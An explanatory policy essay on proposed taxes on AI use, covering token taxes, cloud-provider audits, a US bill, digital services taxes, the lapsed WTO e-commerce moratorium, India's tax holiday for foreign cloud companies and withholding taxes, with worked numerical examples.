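The most detailed proposal comes from three Oxford researchers, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*. They define a token tax as a surcharge on the use of a model, applied at the point of sale. The AI company would pay the government a percentage of what it bills. In their example, a company that charges $1 for a token owes 10 cents at a rate of 10 percent, though real tokens cost a tiny fraction of a cent.

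Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend, so a business that buys a chatbot to serve its own customers would not pay the tax. Irwin and colleagues would also exempt AI companies below a revenue threshold, to protect small domestic firms.

Suppose a person in Argentina pays an American company $20 a month for a chatbot. The company runs the model in a rented data centre in Malaysia and pays the data centre $8 a month for this customer's share of the compute. The table compares a 10 percent token tax in Argentina with a 10 percent tax on data centre receipts in Malaysia. All figures are invented.

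| Situation | Token tax in Argentina | Data centre tax in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| The case as described | $2 to Argentina | $0.80 to Malaysia |
| The company moves the work to Thailand | $2 to Argentina | Nothing |
| The customer is an Argentine business | Nothing | $0.80 to Malaysia |

The American company could escape the token tax only by giving up its Argentine customers, not by moving its chips or headquarters. Argentina would collect the money even if it had no AI chips or AI developers of its own, which Irwin and colleagues consider one of the tax's main advantages. Malaysia would get nothing from the token tax, although its power stations and reservoirs supply the data centre.

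Argentina would need a way to collect the tax from a company that may have no office there. Faivre and Cen point out that governments outside the United States already tax digital services as consumption and have the seller collect the tax at checkout. About 170 countries have a value-added tax (VAT), according to Bloomberg Government. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, suggests that these countries extend their VAT to any digital services it doesn't yet cover instead of creating a new tax. For consumer chatbots, this would have much the same result as a new tax.

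### Cloud companies as auditors

Irwin and colleagues would require cloud providers to count tokens and report the tax due. These companies run models for many AI developers and already record how much compute each customer uses and whether it is for training or inference.

Developers would have a reason to cheat, since outsiders see only the text a model outputs. A developer could report fewer tokens than it billed or secretly use a cheaper model than the customer paid for. It could also misstate the hidden tokens a model produces while working out an answer.

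The audit would have up to three stages. First, in a black-box audit, the cloud provider compares the developer's reported token count with its own records, without looking inside the model. If that fails, the provider ignores the reported count and applies a norm-based rate, which charges the developer for the average number of tokens such a model uses. Norm-based rates come from Norway's oil taxes. The last resort is a white-box audit, in which the developer must show outside auditors how its model generated the answers.

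Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two stages are unsolved research problems, so for now an audit would have to go straight to the third. Developers would probably resist such an audit because it could expose their trade secrets.

Much of this work may be unnecessary, because a tax office can check a tax set as a percentage of revenue without counting tokens. At a 10 percent rate, a developer that receives $50 million from customers owes $5 million. The tax office can check that revenue against invoices and bank records. Token counts matter mainly when the tokens have no price, as with a free chatbot funded by advertising, or when the law sets a fixed charge per token.

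Cloud providers also seem less suited to auditing developers than the proposal suggests. A provider in Malaysia knows how heavily its chips are used, but it may not know where the developer's customers live or what they paid. And Google, Meta and SpaceXAI largely use chips they own. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to these companies, which would then be auditing themselves.

### The exemption for businesses

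The business exemption covers the use of AI that worries many supporters most, which is replacing workers. Irwin and colleagues present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, which aims to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers. But an employer that replaced its call centre with an AI service would pay no token tax, because it is a business customer.

An exemption of this kind works better within a VAT. An online shoe shop can reclaim the VAT on its AI service, but its customers pay VAT on the full price of the shoes, including the part that covers the AI. A separate token tax has no later stage where the government recovers the money.

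Exempting businesses would also greatly reduce revenue, since they probably account for most spending on AI services. If they accounted for three-quarters of $100 billion in sales, a 10 percent tax would raise $2.5 billion with the exemption and $10 billion without it. Tax offices would have to decide how to treat a freelance translator who uses the same chatbot for work and for private letters.

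Dropping the exemption would make the token tax a tax on business inputs, which Korinek and Lockwood advise against, and it might do little to protect jobs. Suppose an American employer pays a call centre worker $40,000, plus $3,060 in payroll tax (7.65 percent). An AI service that does the same work costs $5,000, plus $500 in token tax (10 percent). The employer still saves $37,560 by switching. The government gains the $500 but loses the $3,060 and the worker's own taxes.

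### Companies that run their own models

A company can also download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and run it on its own machines. It then buys no tokens, and no cloud provider sees the work. Irwin and colleagues call this a core problem for their plan. They suggest research into an international register of advanced chips and into hardware that can report how its owner uses it. This would be an elaborate system for collecting a sales tax, and governments have not yet built such a system even for export controls.

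Faivre and Cen warn that taxing only purchased AI could encourage companies to develop their own, though they think a low rate would rarely make this worthwhile. At 3 percent, a company with a $1 million AI bill would avoid $30,000 a year in tax by leaving its supplier, which is less than an engineer's salary. A company with a $100 million bill would avoid $3 million, enough to pay a small team. The problem is smaller if businesses are exempt, because most companies that run their own models would owe nothing anyway.

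### Languages and falling prices

The number of tokens in a sentence depends on the model and the language. Suppose a model splits a sentence into 20 tokens in English and 40 in Thai. A fixed charge per token would tax the Thai speaker twice as much for the same sentence. A tax set as a percentage of the price would do the same if the developer charged by the token, but not if both customers paid the same monthly subscription.

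Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates for different languages and model families, which an independent commission would have to keep updating as developers released new models. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that it is hard even to define a token. His objection is strong against a fixed charge per token, but a percentage tax can be calculated from the price alone.

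Falling prices affect the two designs in opposite ways. Suppose a developer sells a trillion tokens at $10 per million, for $10 million in sales. A 10 percent tax and a fixed charge of $1 per million tokens would each raise $1 million. If the price then drops to $1 per million and customers use five times as many tokens, sales fall to $5 million and the percentage tax raises only $500,000. The fixed charge would raise $5 million on the same use, but it would now double the price, so many customers would presumably use fewer tokens.

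Receipts from a percentage tax grow only if use rises faster than the price falls. This could happen through Jevons' paradox, which Irwin and colleagues discuss. It is named after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. But a government could not safely rely on such growth to fund pensions.

### Tokens or operations

A government could instead tax the operations that chips perform. Irwin and colleagues consider this one of the most serious alternatives and accept that it may be easier to audit. Their main objection is that operations are an unstable measure of the work AI replaces. In their example, a model writes a website's code in 1,000 tokens, and engineers later halve the operations it needs. The tax on operations would fall by half, although the code replaces as much human work as before. They argue that a token tax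 would stay the same because the number of tokens has not changed.

This is true of a fixed charge per token, but the proposed tax is a percentage of the price. If competition cut the price of the code from 2 cents to 1 cent, a 10 percent token tax would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 cents, the same proportional drop as in the tax on operations. The token tax would stay constant only if the developer kept the whole saving as profit. The number of tokens can also change, since a better model might write the same website in 500.

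A better argument for the token tax is that it applies where AI is used. A developer could avoid a tax on operations, or one on data centres, by moving the work abroad.

Unlike a token tax, the tax on operations applies directly to training. A token tax still reaches a commercial developer's training costs indirectly, because the developer has to recover them from sales and the tax applies to the full price. It doesn't reach the training costs of developers that give their models away or companies that train models only for their own use. Irwin and colleagues are open to combining the two taxes, which would cover those cases but restore some of the incentive to move.

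### Backers and a bill in Congress

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the most prominent backer from the industry. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief reports that in 2025 he suggested a 3 percent levy on revenue from the use of models, while acknowledging that it was not in his economic interest. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) describes a later, broader proposal to tax "relevant companies" or raise the capital gains tax if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour.

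Tom Steyer, a Democrat, proposed a token tax while running for governor of California in 2026. Large AI companies would pay "a fraction of a cent" for each unit of data, and the money would go into a public investment fund. Bloomberg Government noted in May that he had not specified the fraction. It would have to be extremely small, because if the unit were a token, a tax of a hundredth of a cent would come to $100 per million tokens, ten times the price of a model that sells for $10 per million.

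Steyer's campaign said the tax would apply to large-scale corporate use, not consumers, the reverse of what Irwin and colleagues recommend. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, also wants to tax commercial use, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*. These politicians want the tax to fall on employers that automate jobs, which a business exemption would prevent.

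Nobody appears to have enacted a token tax yet, but Democratic U.S. Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced a bill for one in August, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). Casar argues in The American Prospect that the tax is feasible because AI companies already track usage to bill their largest customers.

*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would make large AI companies pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is more. Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 percent. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care.

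Despite its name, the bill would mostly work as a tax on revenue. Two percent of token value exceeds 3 percent of revenue only when the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times the revenue, so a developer that sells everything at the market price would pay the 3 percent. The token calculation would matter for a company that gives away a lot of its service or sells it well below the market price.

The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) explains that, under the bill, a company running an open-weight model would pay the tax itself if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. Such use could be hard to prove. A hospital might install a model to help with paperwork and, a year later, decide not to replace two clerks who retire. The tax office would also have to put a value on tokens that nobody sold.

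The House referred the bill to two committees. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### Digital services taxes and American retaliation

A token tax in Argentina or France would fall largely on American companies, and the US government has fought similar taxes before. Several countries, mostly in Europe, have digital services taxes, which take a percentage of large companies' local revenue from services such as online advertising and marketplaces. Governments adopted them because a company could earn a lot from a country's residents while reporting its profits elsewhere.

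France introduced a 3 percent digital services tax in 2019. The US government concluded that it discriminated against American companies and announced 25 percent tariffs on $1.3 billion of French goods, but suspended them before they took effect. France kept its tax. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its own 3 percent tax. Two days later, just before the first payments were due, Canada announced that it would repeal the tax. Canada had far more to lose than France because it sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States.

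*Tariffs by Another Name*, a Tax Foundation paper by Cole, makes the economic case against digital services taxes. Like the Senate staff's tax, these taxes apply to revenue, so they fall hardest on companies with thin margins. Companies also may not be able to deduct them from their income tax at home. Cole objects especially to thresholds based on worldwide revenue, because they can tax one company and exempt another that sells the same service in the same country.

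The revenue threshold that Irwin and colleagues propose could raise the same objection. It would protect a small Argentine chatbot company, but it would also help the US government argue that the tax targets American companies. A token tax on every seller would be easier to defend and closer to an ordinary VAT.

Irwin and colleagues expect the United States and China to resist token taxes in smaller countries, and recommend that groups of countries adopt them together. They cite the EU, which passed its privacy law and its AI Act despite American opposition. A large group would be harder to punish, and AI companies could not easily abandon its customers. But the United States could still put tariffs on members' cars or wine, and a government with important exporters might decide the revenue wasn't worth a trade dispute. The United States would have a weaker case against these taxes if Congress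 passed its own.

### The lapsed WTO ban on customs duties

From 1998, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) repeatedly promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. They failed to renew the promise at a meeting in Cameroon, and it expired on March 30, 2026, according to the accounting firm PwC (2026). Members had long disagreed about what it covered. *WTO Moratorium for Tariffs on Electronic Transmissions from Nostalgia to Pragmatism* (2026), from the World Trade Institute, explains that some interpretations include the digital content as well as the transmission itself, and a separate PwC briefing lists cloud services as covered.

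Two smaller groups have kept the ban among themselves. Sixty-six members, with about 70 percent of world trade, agreed to go ahead with an e-commerce pact that includes it. The United States and 18 others, including Japan, South Korea and Argentina, pledged separately to keep the ban, according to Digital Watch's *WTO members form duty-free pact after e-commerce moratorium lapses*.

Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that those four countries questioned the first agreement's standing in the WTO, while Singapore and China defended the interim arrangements. In October the WTO's General Council discussed reform of the organisation for two days without deciding anything about the lapsed ban, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

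The ban never prevented a country from taxing domestic and foreign sellers alike, so Argentina can keep its pledge and still adopt a token tax on all of them. The lapse allows countries outside the two groups to impose a duty that applies only to AI services from abroad. According to IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026), countries are unlikely to introduce such duties immediately because of the practical difficulties. Customs officers can't stop and inspect an answer at the border, and a single subscription may pay for answers from data centres in several countries.

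Such a duty would also bring back the incentive that the token tax aims to remove. If Brazil charged 10 percent on answers from Virginia and nothing on answers from São Paulo, an American developer could avoid the duty by serving Brazilians from chips in Brazil. Large countries might welcome the data centres this would bring. A small country would be more likely to get more expensive AI, because few companies would build there just to avoid a duty on a small number of customers.

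## India's tax holiday for foreign cloud companies

In its budget of February 1, 2026, India promised not to tax until March 31, 2047 the income that foreign cloud companies earn by using Indian data centres. The holiday covers a foreign company that buys computing from an Indian data centre and sells cloud services to customers around the world, but not the Indian company that runs the data centre. Its main purpose is to settle whether a foreign company becomes taxable in India by using computers there.

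### When a server counts as a place of business

Under most tax treaties, a country may tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there, usually a fixed place such as an office or factory. *Taxing Cross-Border Services* (Hebous, Crowley and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, traces this system to 1928, when a company generally needed premises in a country to do much business there.

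A server can be a permanent establishment even if nobody works on site. Under the commentary to the model tax treaty of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, automated equipment can be a place of business if it stays in one place long enough and does an essential part of the company's work. Storing spare copies of files might be too minor to count, but a cloud company's servers do the work that its customers pay for.

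It is harder to decide whose place of business a server is. It counts as the foreign company's only if the company has it at its disposal, which depends largely on who controls it. A shop that pays a hosting firm to run its website has only bought a service, because the hosting firm chooses the machine, repairs it and can move the website to another one. If the shop rents a locked room, fills it with its own servers and decides what they do, it has something much closer to a branch. A cloud company that rents a whole Indian data centre falls between these cases, because a local operator may own the building and the machines while engineers in Seattle decide which jobs the chips run.

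Earlier Indian rulings gave foreign cloud companies reason to worry that using data centres in India would expose them to tax there. *Rewiring digital nexus* (Vasudevan, Bharadwaj and Manaktala, 2026) describes a 2007 decision in which a Delhi tax tribunal found that Galileo, a travel booking company, had a permanent establishment, or taxable presence, in the computer terminals it supplied to Indian travel agents. In 2018 another Indian authority reached a similar conclusion about the processors that connected Indian customers to MasterCard's network, even though an Indian subsidiary owned and maintained them. The authority gave more weight to control than to ownership. The case against a cloud company could be stronger, because a data centre full of AI chips does far more of the company's work than the terminals did of Galileo's.

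A permanent establishment would have let India tax only the profit attributable to a company's Indian operation. But nobody could reliably predict how much profit tax officials would attribute to it, because an AI service also depends on software and sales staff elsewhere. An article in Legal 500, a guide to law firms, describes the fear that officials might attribute some of a company's global revenue to India. For a company with $50 billion of worldwide profit, each percentage point of that profit attributed to India would add $500 million to its taxable profit there.

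### Who qualifies

The budget bill, as reproduced by TaxGuru, exempts income from "procuring data centre services". It defines these services to include servers, operating systems and staff as well as land, buildings and cooling, so a foreign company can buy the use of working computers and not just floor space. Parliament relaxed several of the exemption's conditions in August 2026 through the Lok Sabha's *Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*.

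| Condition | Original law | After the August amendment |
|---|---|---|
| The government names the foreign company as eligible | Required | Dropped |
| The government approves the data centre | Required | Dropped |
| An Indian company operates the data centre | It must also own it | It may own or lease it |
| The foreign company owns and operates none of the infrastructure | Required | Required |
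| Sales to users in India go through an Indian reseller | Required | Required |
| The foreign company reports information to the government | Required | Required |

The president approved the amendment on August 17, according to Outlook Business (2026), and it applies from April 1. The tax department considers reporting sufficient without individual approvals, according to TaxGuru's *FAQs — The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*. The government can still add conditions for data centres through rules, but it does not appear to have done so yet.

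The finance ministry confirmed in Business Today's *Budget 2026* (2026) that the Indian operator can be a subsidiary of the foreign cloud company. Microsoft could therefore set up an Indian company to own the chips, then buy computing from it. American export rules and the EU's proposed cloud rules depend on a company's ultimate owner, whereas India's tax holiday requires only that the operator be an Indian company.

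The foreign company must not own the chips. If Google wanted to install its own TPUs, for example, it would have to transfer them to an Indian company. Vasudevan and colleagues point out that the law doesn't define "own" or "operate", which could cause trouble when a cloud company keeps some of its own equipment in the building.

Lawyers also disagree about how much protection the holiday gives. Vasudevan and colleagues think a company that meets the conditions is exempt even if a treaty would have let India tax it. Dani, Chowdhury and Kapoor (2026), in *Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*, warn that a company with significant control over the servers could have a permanent establishment and lose the exemption. The first reading makes more sense of the law, because a holiday that ended whenever a permanent establishment existed would mostly exempt income that India could not tax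 anyway. But every cloud company controls its software remotely, so a cautious one will still want legal advice until the government clarifies what "operate" means.

Other activities in India can also create a permanent establishment. Dani and colleagues give the examples of a reseller that regularly agrees contracts on the foreign company's behalf and employees the foreign company lends to the reseller.

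### Indian customers and the 15 percent margin

The reseller condition keeps some income from Indian customers taxable. Suppose an Indian bank pays a reseller $100 for computing, and the reseller pays the foreign cloud company $95. India taxes the $5 the reseller keeps, less its expenses. The government says this arrangement keeps domestic sales within the tax system, but Vasudevan and colleagues argue that the foreign company's $95 may be exempt if its business is selling computing. They think the exemption is less likely to cover all the income of a streaming service that only stores its films in India.

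The government also had to prevent foreign companies from paying their Indian data centre subsidiaries so little that the subsidiaries made almost no taxable profit. Tax officials normally check such prices against what unrelated companies would have charged, which can lead to long disputes. Under the Income Tax Department's *Safe harbour for eligible international transactions* (2026), they will accept the price if the subsidiary's profit is at least 15 percent of its operating expenses.

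This rule has no size limit, unlike the equivalent rule for information technology services. It applies in blocks of three years from 2026–27 and continues unless the government changes it. A company planning to run a data centre for 20 years can therefore be less certain of the margin than of the holiday.

### The tax bill with and without the holiday

Suppose an American cloud company sells $2 billion of computing a year from an Indian data centre to customers outside India. Its Indian subsidiary spends $1 billion a year running the data centre, including depreciation of the chips. With the 15 percent margin, the parent pays the subsidiary $1.15 billion. The parent spends another $350 million on software and sales, so its own profit is

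$2,000 million − $1,150 million − $350 million = $500 million.

The table uses Indian tax rates of 25 percent for the subsidiary and 35 percent for the parent, which are close to the actual rates.

| Situation | Indian tax on the subsidiary | Indian tax on the parent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the holiday | $37.5 million | None | $37.5 million |
| No holiday, no permanent establishment | $37.5 million | None | $37.5 million |
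| No holiday, half the parent's profit attributed to India | $37.5 million | $87.5 million | $125 million |
| No holiday, all of it attributed to India | $37.5 million | $175 million | $212.5 million |

If the parent has no permanent establishment in India, the holiday costs India nothing and saves the company no tax, though it relieves the company of worry about being taxed. If India could have taxed half the parent's profit, the holiday costs India $87.5 million a year.

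The company could save less than the $87.5 million in Indian tax that the holiday waives, because the United States generally lets companies subtract foreign income tax from the American tax on the same income. At the 21 percent US rate, tax on half the parent's profit would be $52.5 million. If the company could use Indian tax to offset all of that, the holiday would save it only $35 million. The other $52.5 million would go to the American government instead of the Indian one.

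### Investments before and after the budget

Most of the large investment announcements came before the tax holiday. In late 2025, Google announced $15 billion for an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, Microsoft announced $17.5 billion for cloud and AI in India, and Amazon announced $35 billion across all its Indian businesses. Two weeks after the budget, *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026), from the government's Press Information Bureau, reported that nearly $70 billion of data centre investment was already under way and that another $90 billion had been announced.

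The electronics and technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the holiday could attract $200 billion, according to Business Today. It is unclear whether this forecast includes the $160 billion of existing projects. If it does, the holiday would account for at most $40 billion. Digital Terminal's *Lok Sabha Passes Finance Bill Backing $70 Billion Data Centre Investment Push* reports that the finance minister again cited nearly $70 billion of ongoing investment when the lower house passed the budget bill. The holiday can't have caused projects that were already under way when the government announced it.

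The tax holiday could still affect whether companies finish those projects and whom they serve from them. Companies can easily cancel announced projects, and without the holiday, a company that expected a tax dispute might have kept its Indian data centres for Indian customers. A rise in the share of Indian computing sold abroad would therefore be better evidence that the holiday is having an effect than another large investment total. It is too early to expect such a rise, because companies needed individual approval until August.

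India's cloud data centre capacity is still small, at about 1,280 megawatts according to PIB, only slightly more than Johor's. PIB cites a projection that it will be four or five times as large by 2030. Much of that growth would probably happen without the holiday, because companies have other reasons to build in a country with 1.4 billion people.

### What India gains

The clearest public gain is tax on the Indian companies that run the data centres, which in the example comes to $37.5 million a year on $2 billion of sales. The data centres will create few permanent jobs. At Malaysia's estimate of one or two permanent staff per megawatt, the projected growth to 2030 would create roughly 4,000 to 10,000 on-site jobs.

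India also gets legal authority over the chips, which are on its territory and belong to a company subject to Indian law. In an emergency, its government could give that company orders that it could not give to a data centre in Singapore. But an American parent would still control the software and decide which customers to serve. The holiday reserves no computing time for Indian researchers or start-ups. The industry group Nasscom opposed using the holiday to impose "wider investment, capacity, or sourcing conditions", according to IANS's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026). Such conditions would make the holiday less attractive, but without them India is relying on the data centres to bring wider benefits.

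Business Today reports that an association of local data centre operators objected to the budget's description of Indian businesses as "resellers". Vaishnaw replied to similar concerns that domestic and foreign investors would get equal treatment, according to Outlook Business' *Domestic Data Centres to Get Same Tax Benefits as Foreign Firms*. This is true of companies that run data centres, since they all pay Indian tax, but less so of companies that sell cloud services. An Indian cloud company with the same business as in the example would make a profit of $650 million and owe India $162.5 million. The American group would owe India $37.5 million and, at 21 percent, the United States $105 million, for a total of $142.5 million. The Indian company's disadvantage would be much larger against a rival that booked its profit in a country with no corporate tax.

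### The global minimum tax

An international agreement from 2021 limits how much large companies gain by booking profit in a country that doesn't tax it. It sets a minimum tax of 15 percent for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million, calculated separately for each country where they operate. If a group pays less than that in one country, that country can collect the difference. If the country doesn't, the parent company's government or another participating country may. A zero rate can therefore result in revenue for another government instead of savings for the company.

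India's holiday is less exposed to this than an ordinary tax holiday because the Indian data centre company still pays about 25 percent. The exempt profit normally counts in the country where the foreign cloud company books it. If that country charged no tax on the $500 million in the example, the top-up could be as much as

$500 million × 15 percent = $75 million.

The minimum tax would be a weaker limit if India exempted the data centre company as well. Groups can exclude from the tax an amount of profit equal to a percentage of their payroll and physical assets in a country, and data centres have a lot of expensive equipment. The percentage for assets is falling to 5 percent by 2033. Even at that rate, a group with $3 billion of data centre equipment and buildings in India could exclude $150 million, which is the Indian subsidiary's entire profit in the example.

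American groups also have a large exemption. Under a January 2026 deal, participating countries agreed not to collect top-up tax on the profits these groups earn in other countries, although a host country can still charge its own top-up tax on profits earned within its borders. The United States has a separate minimum tax on foreign subsidiaries' profits, usually at a rate slightly below 15 percent. The largest cloud companies are American, so the global agreement does less to limit tax competition for their data centres than it would if its 15 percent minimum fully applied to them.

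### Taxing the customer's payment instead

Some governments want to tax foreign cloud companies in the countries where their customers are. One method is a withholding tax, which the customer deducts from a payment before sending the rest abroad. Paraguay applies this kind of tax to digital services used in the country. Business customers withhold the tax themselves, while banks and other payment companies do it for consumers, according to Hebous and colleagues.

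The tax is simple to collect from a business but, like the data centre tax proposed in the US Senate, ignores whether the cloud company makes a profit. The customer may also end up paying it. Suppose a company in Paraguay owes $1 million for cloud services, the tax is 4 percent, and the contract says the provider must receive the full amount. The customer has to pay

$1,000,000 ÷ 0.96 ≈ $1,041,700,

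and the extra $41,700 goes to the government.

Tax treaties often prevent the customer's country from taxing a foreign cloud provider that has no permanent establishment there. In 2021, the United Nations added an optional article to its model treaty that lets the customer's country tax automated digital services, including cloud computing, and recommended a rate of 3 or 4 percent. A broader article, agreed in 2025, covers most cross-border services. Hebous and colleagues find no treaty in force that includes either article.

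UN members are negotiating a protocol that could make such taxes more common. The Next Web's *UN draft protocol would expand nations’ right to tax tech giants* describes a draft from May 5, 2026, that covers cloud computing, which most digital services taxes leave out. The draft left the tax rates open. Negotiators aim to finish in 2027, but countries would still have to ratify the protocol after that. The United States has long resisted such taxes.

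India is among the strongest supporters of taxing digital companies where their customers are. This is consistent with its tax holiday because, as with a token tax, a cloud company can move its chips but not its customers. Other countries could likewise tax services sold from India to customers there. If half the $2 billion of sales in the example went to countries with a 4 percent withholding tax, those countries would collect $40 million, slightly more than India would.

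Hebous and colleagues cite a study for the International Chamber of Commerce, which found that a broad tax on service payments could reduce trade and investment enough to cancel out the revenue it raises. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, replied that the study exaggerates the costs and undervalues the protection of countries' tax revenue. Both views are predictions, since no country has tried the new UN article.

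Hebous and colleagues, whose views are not necessarily the IMF's, prefer VAT because treaties don't restrict it and it doesn't make computing more expensive for businesses that can reclaim it. These are strong reasons to use VAT if a government wants revenue from its residents' use of AI. But many supporters of the UN protocol want the customer's country to get a share of the cloud company's profit, which VAT doesn't provide.
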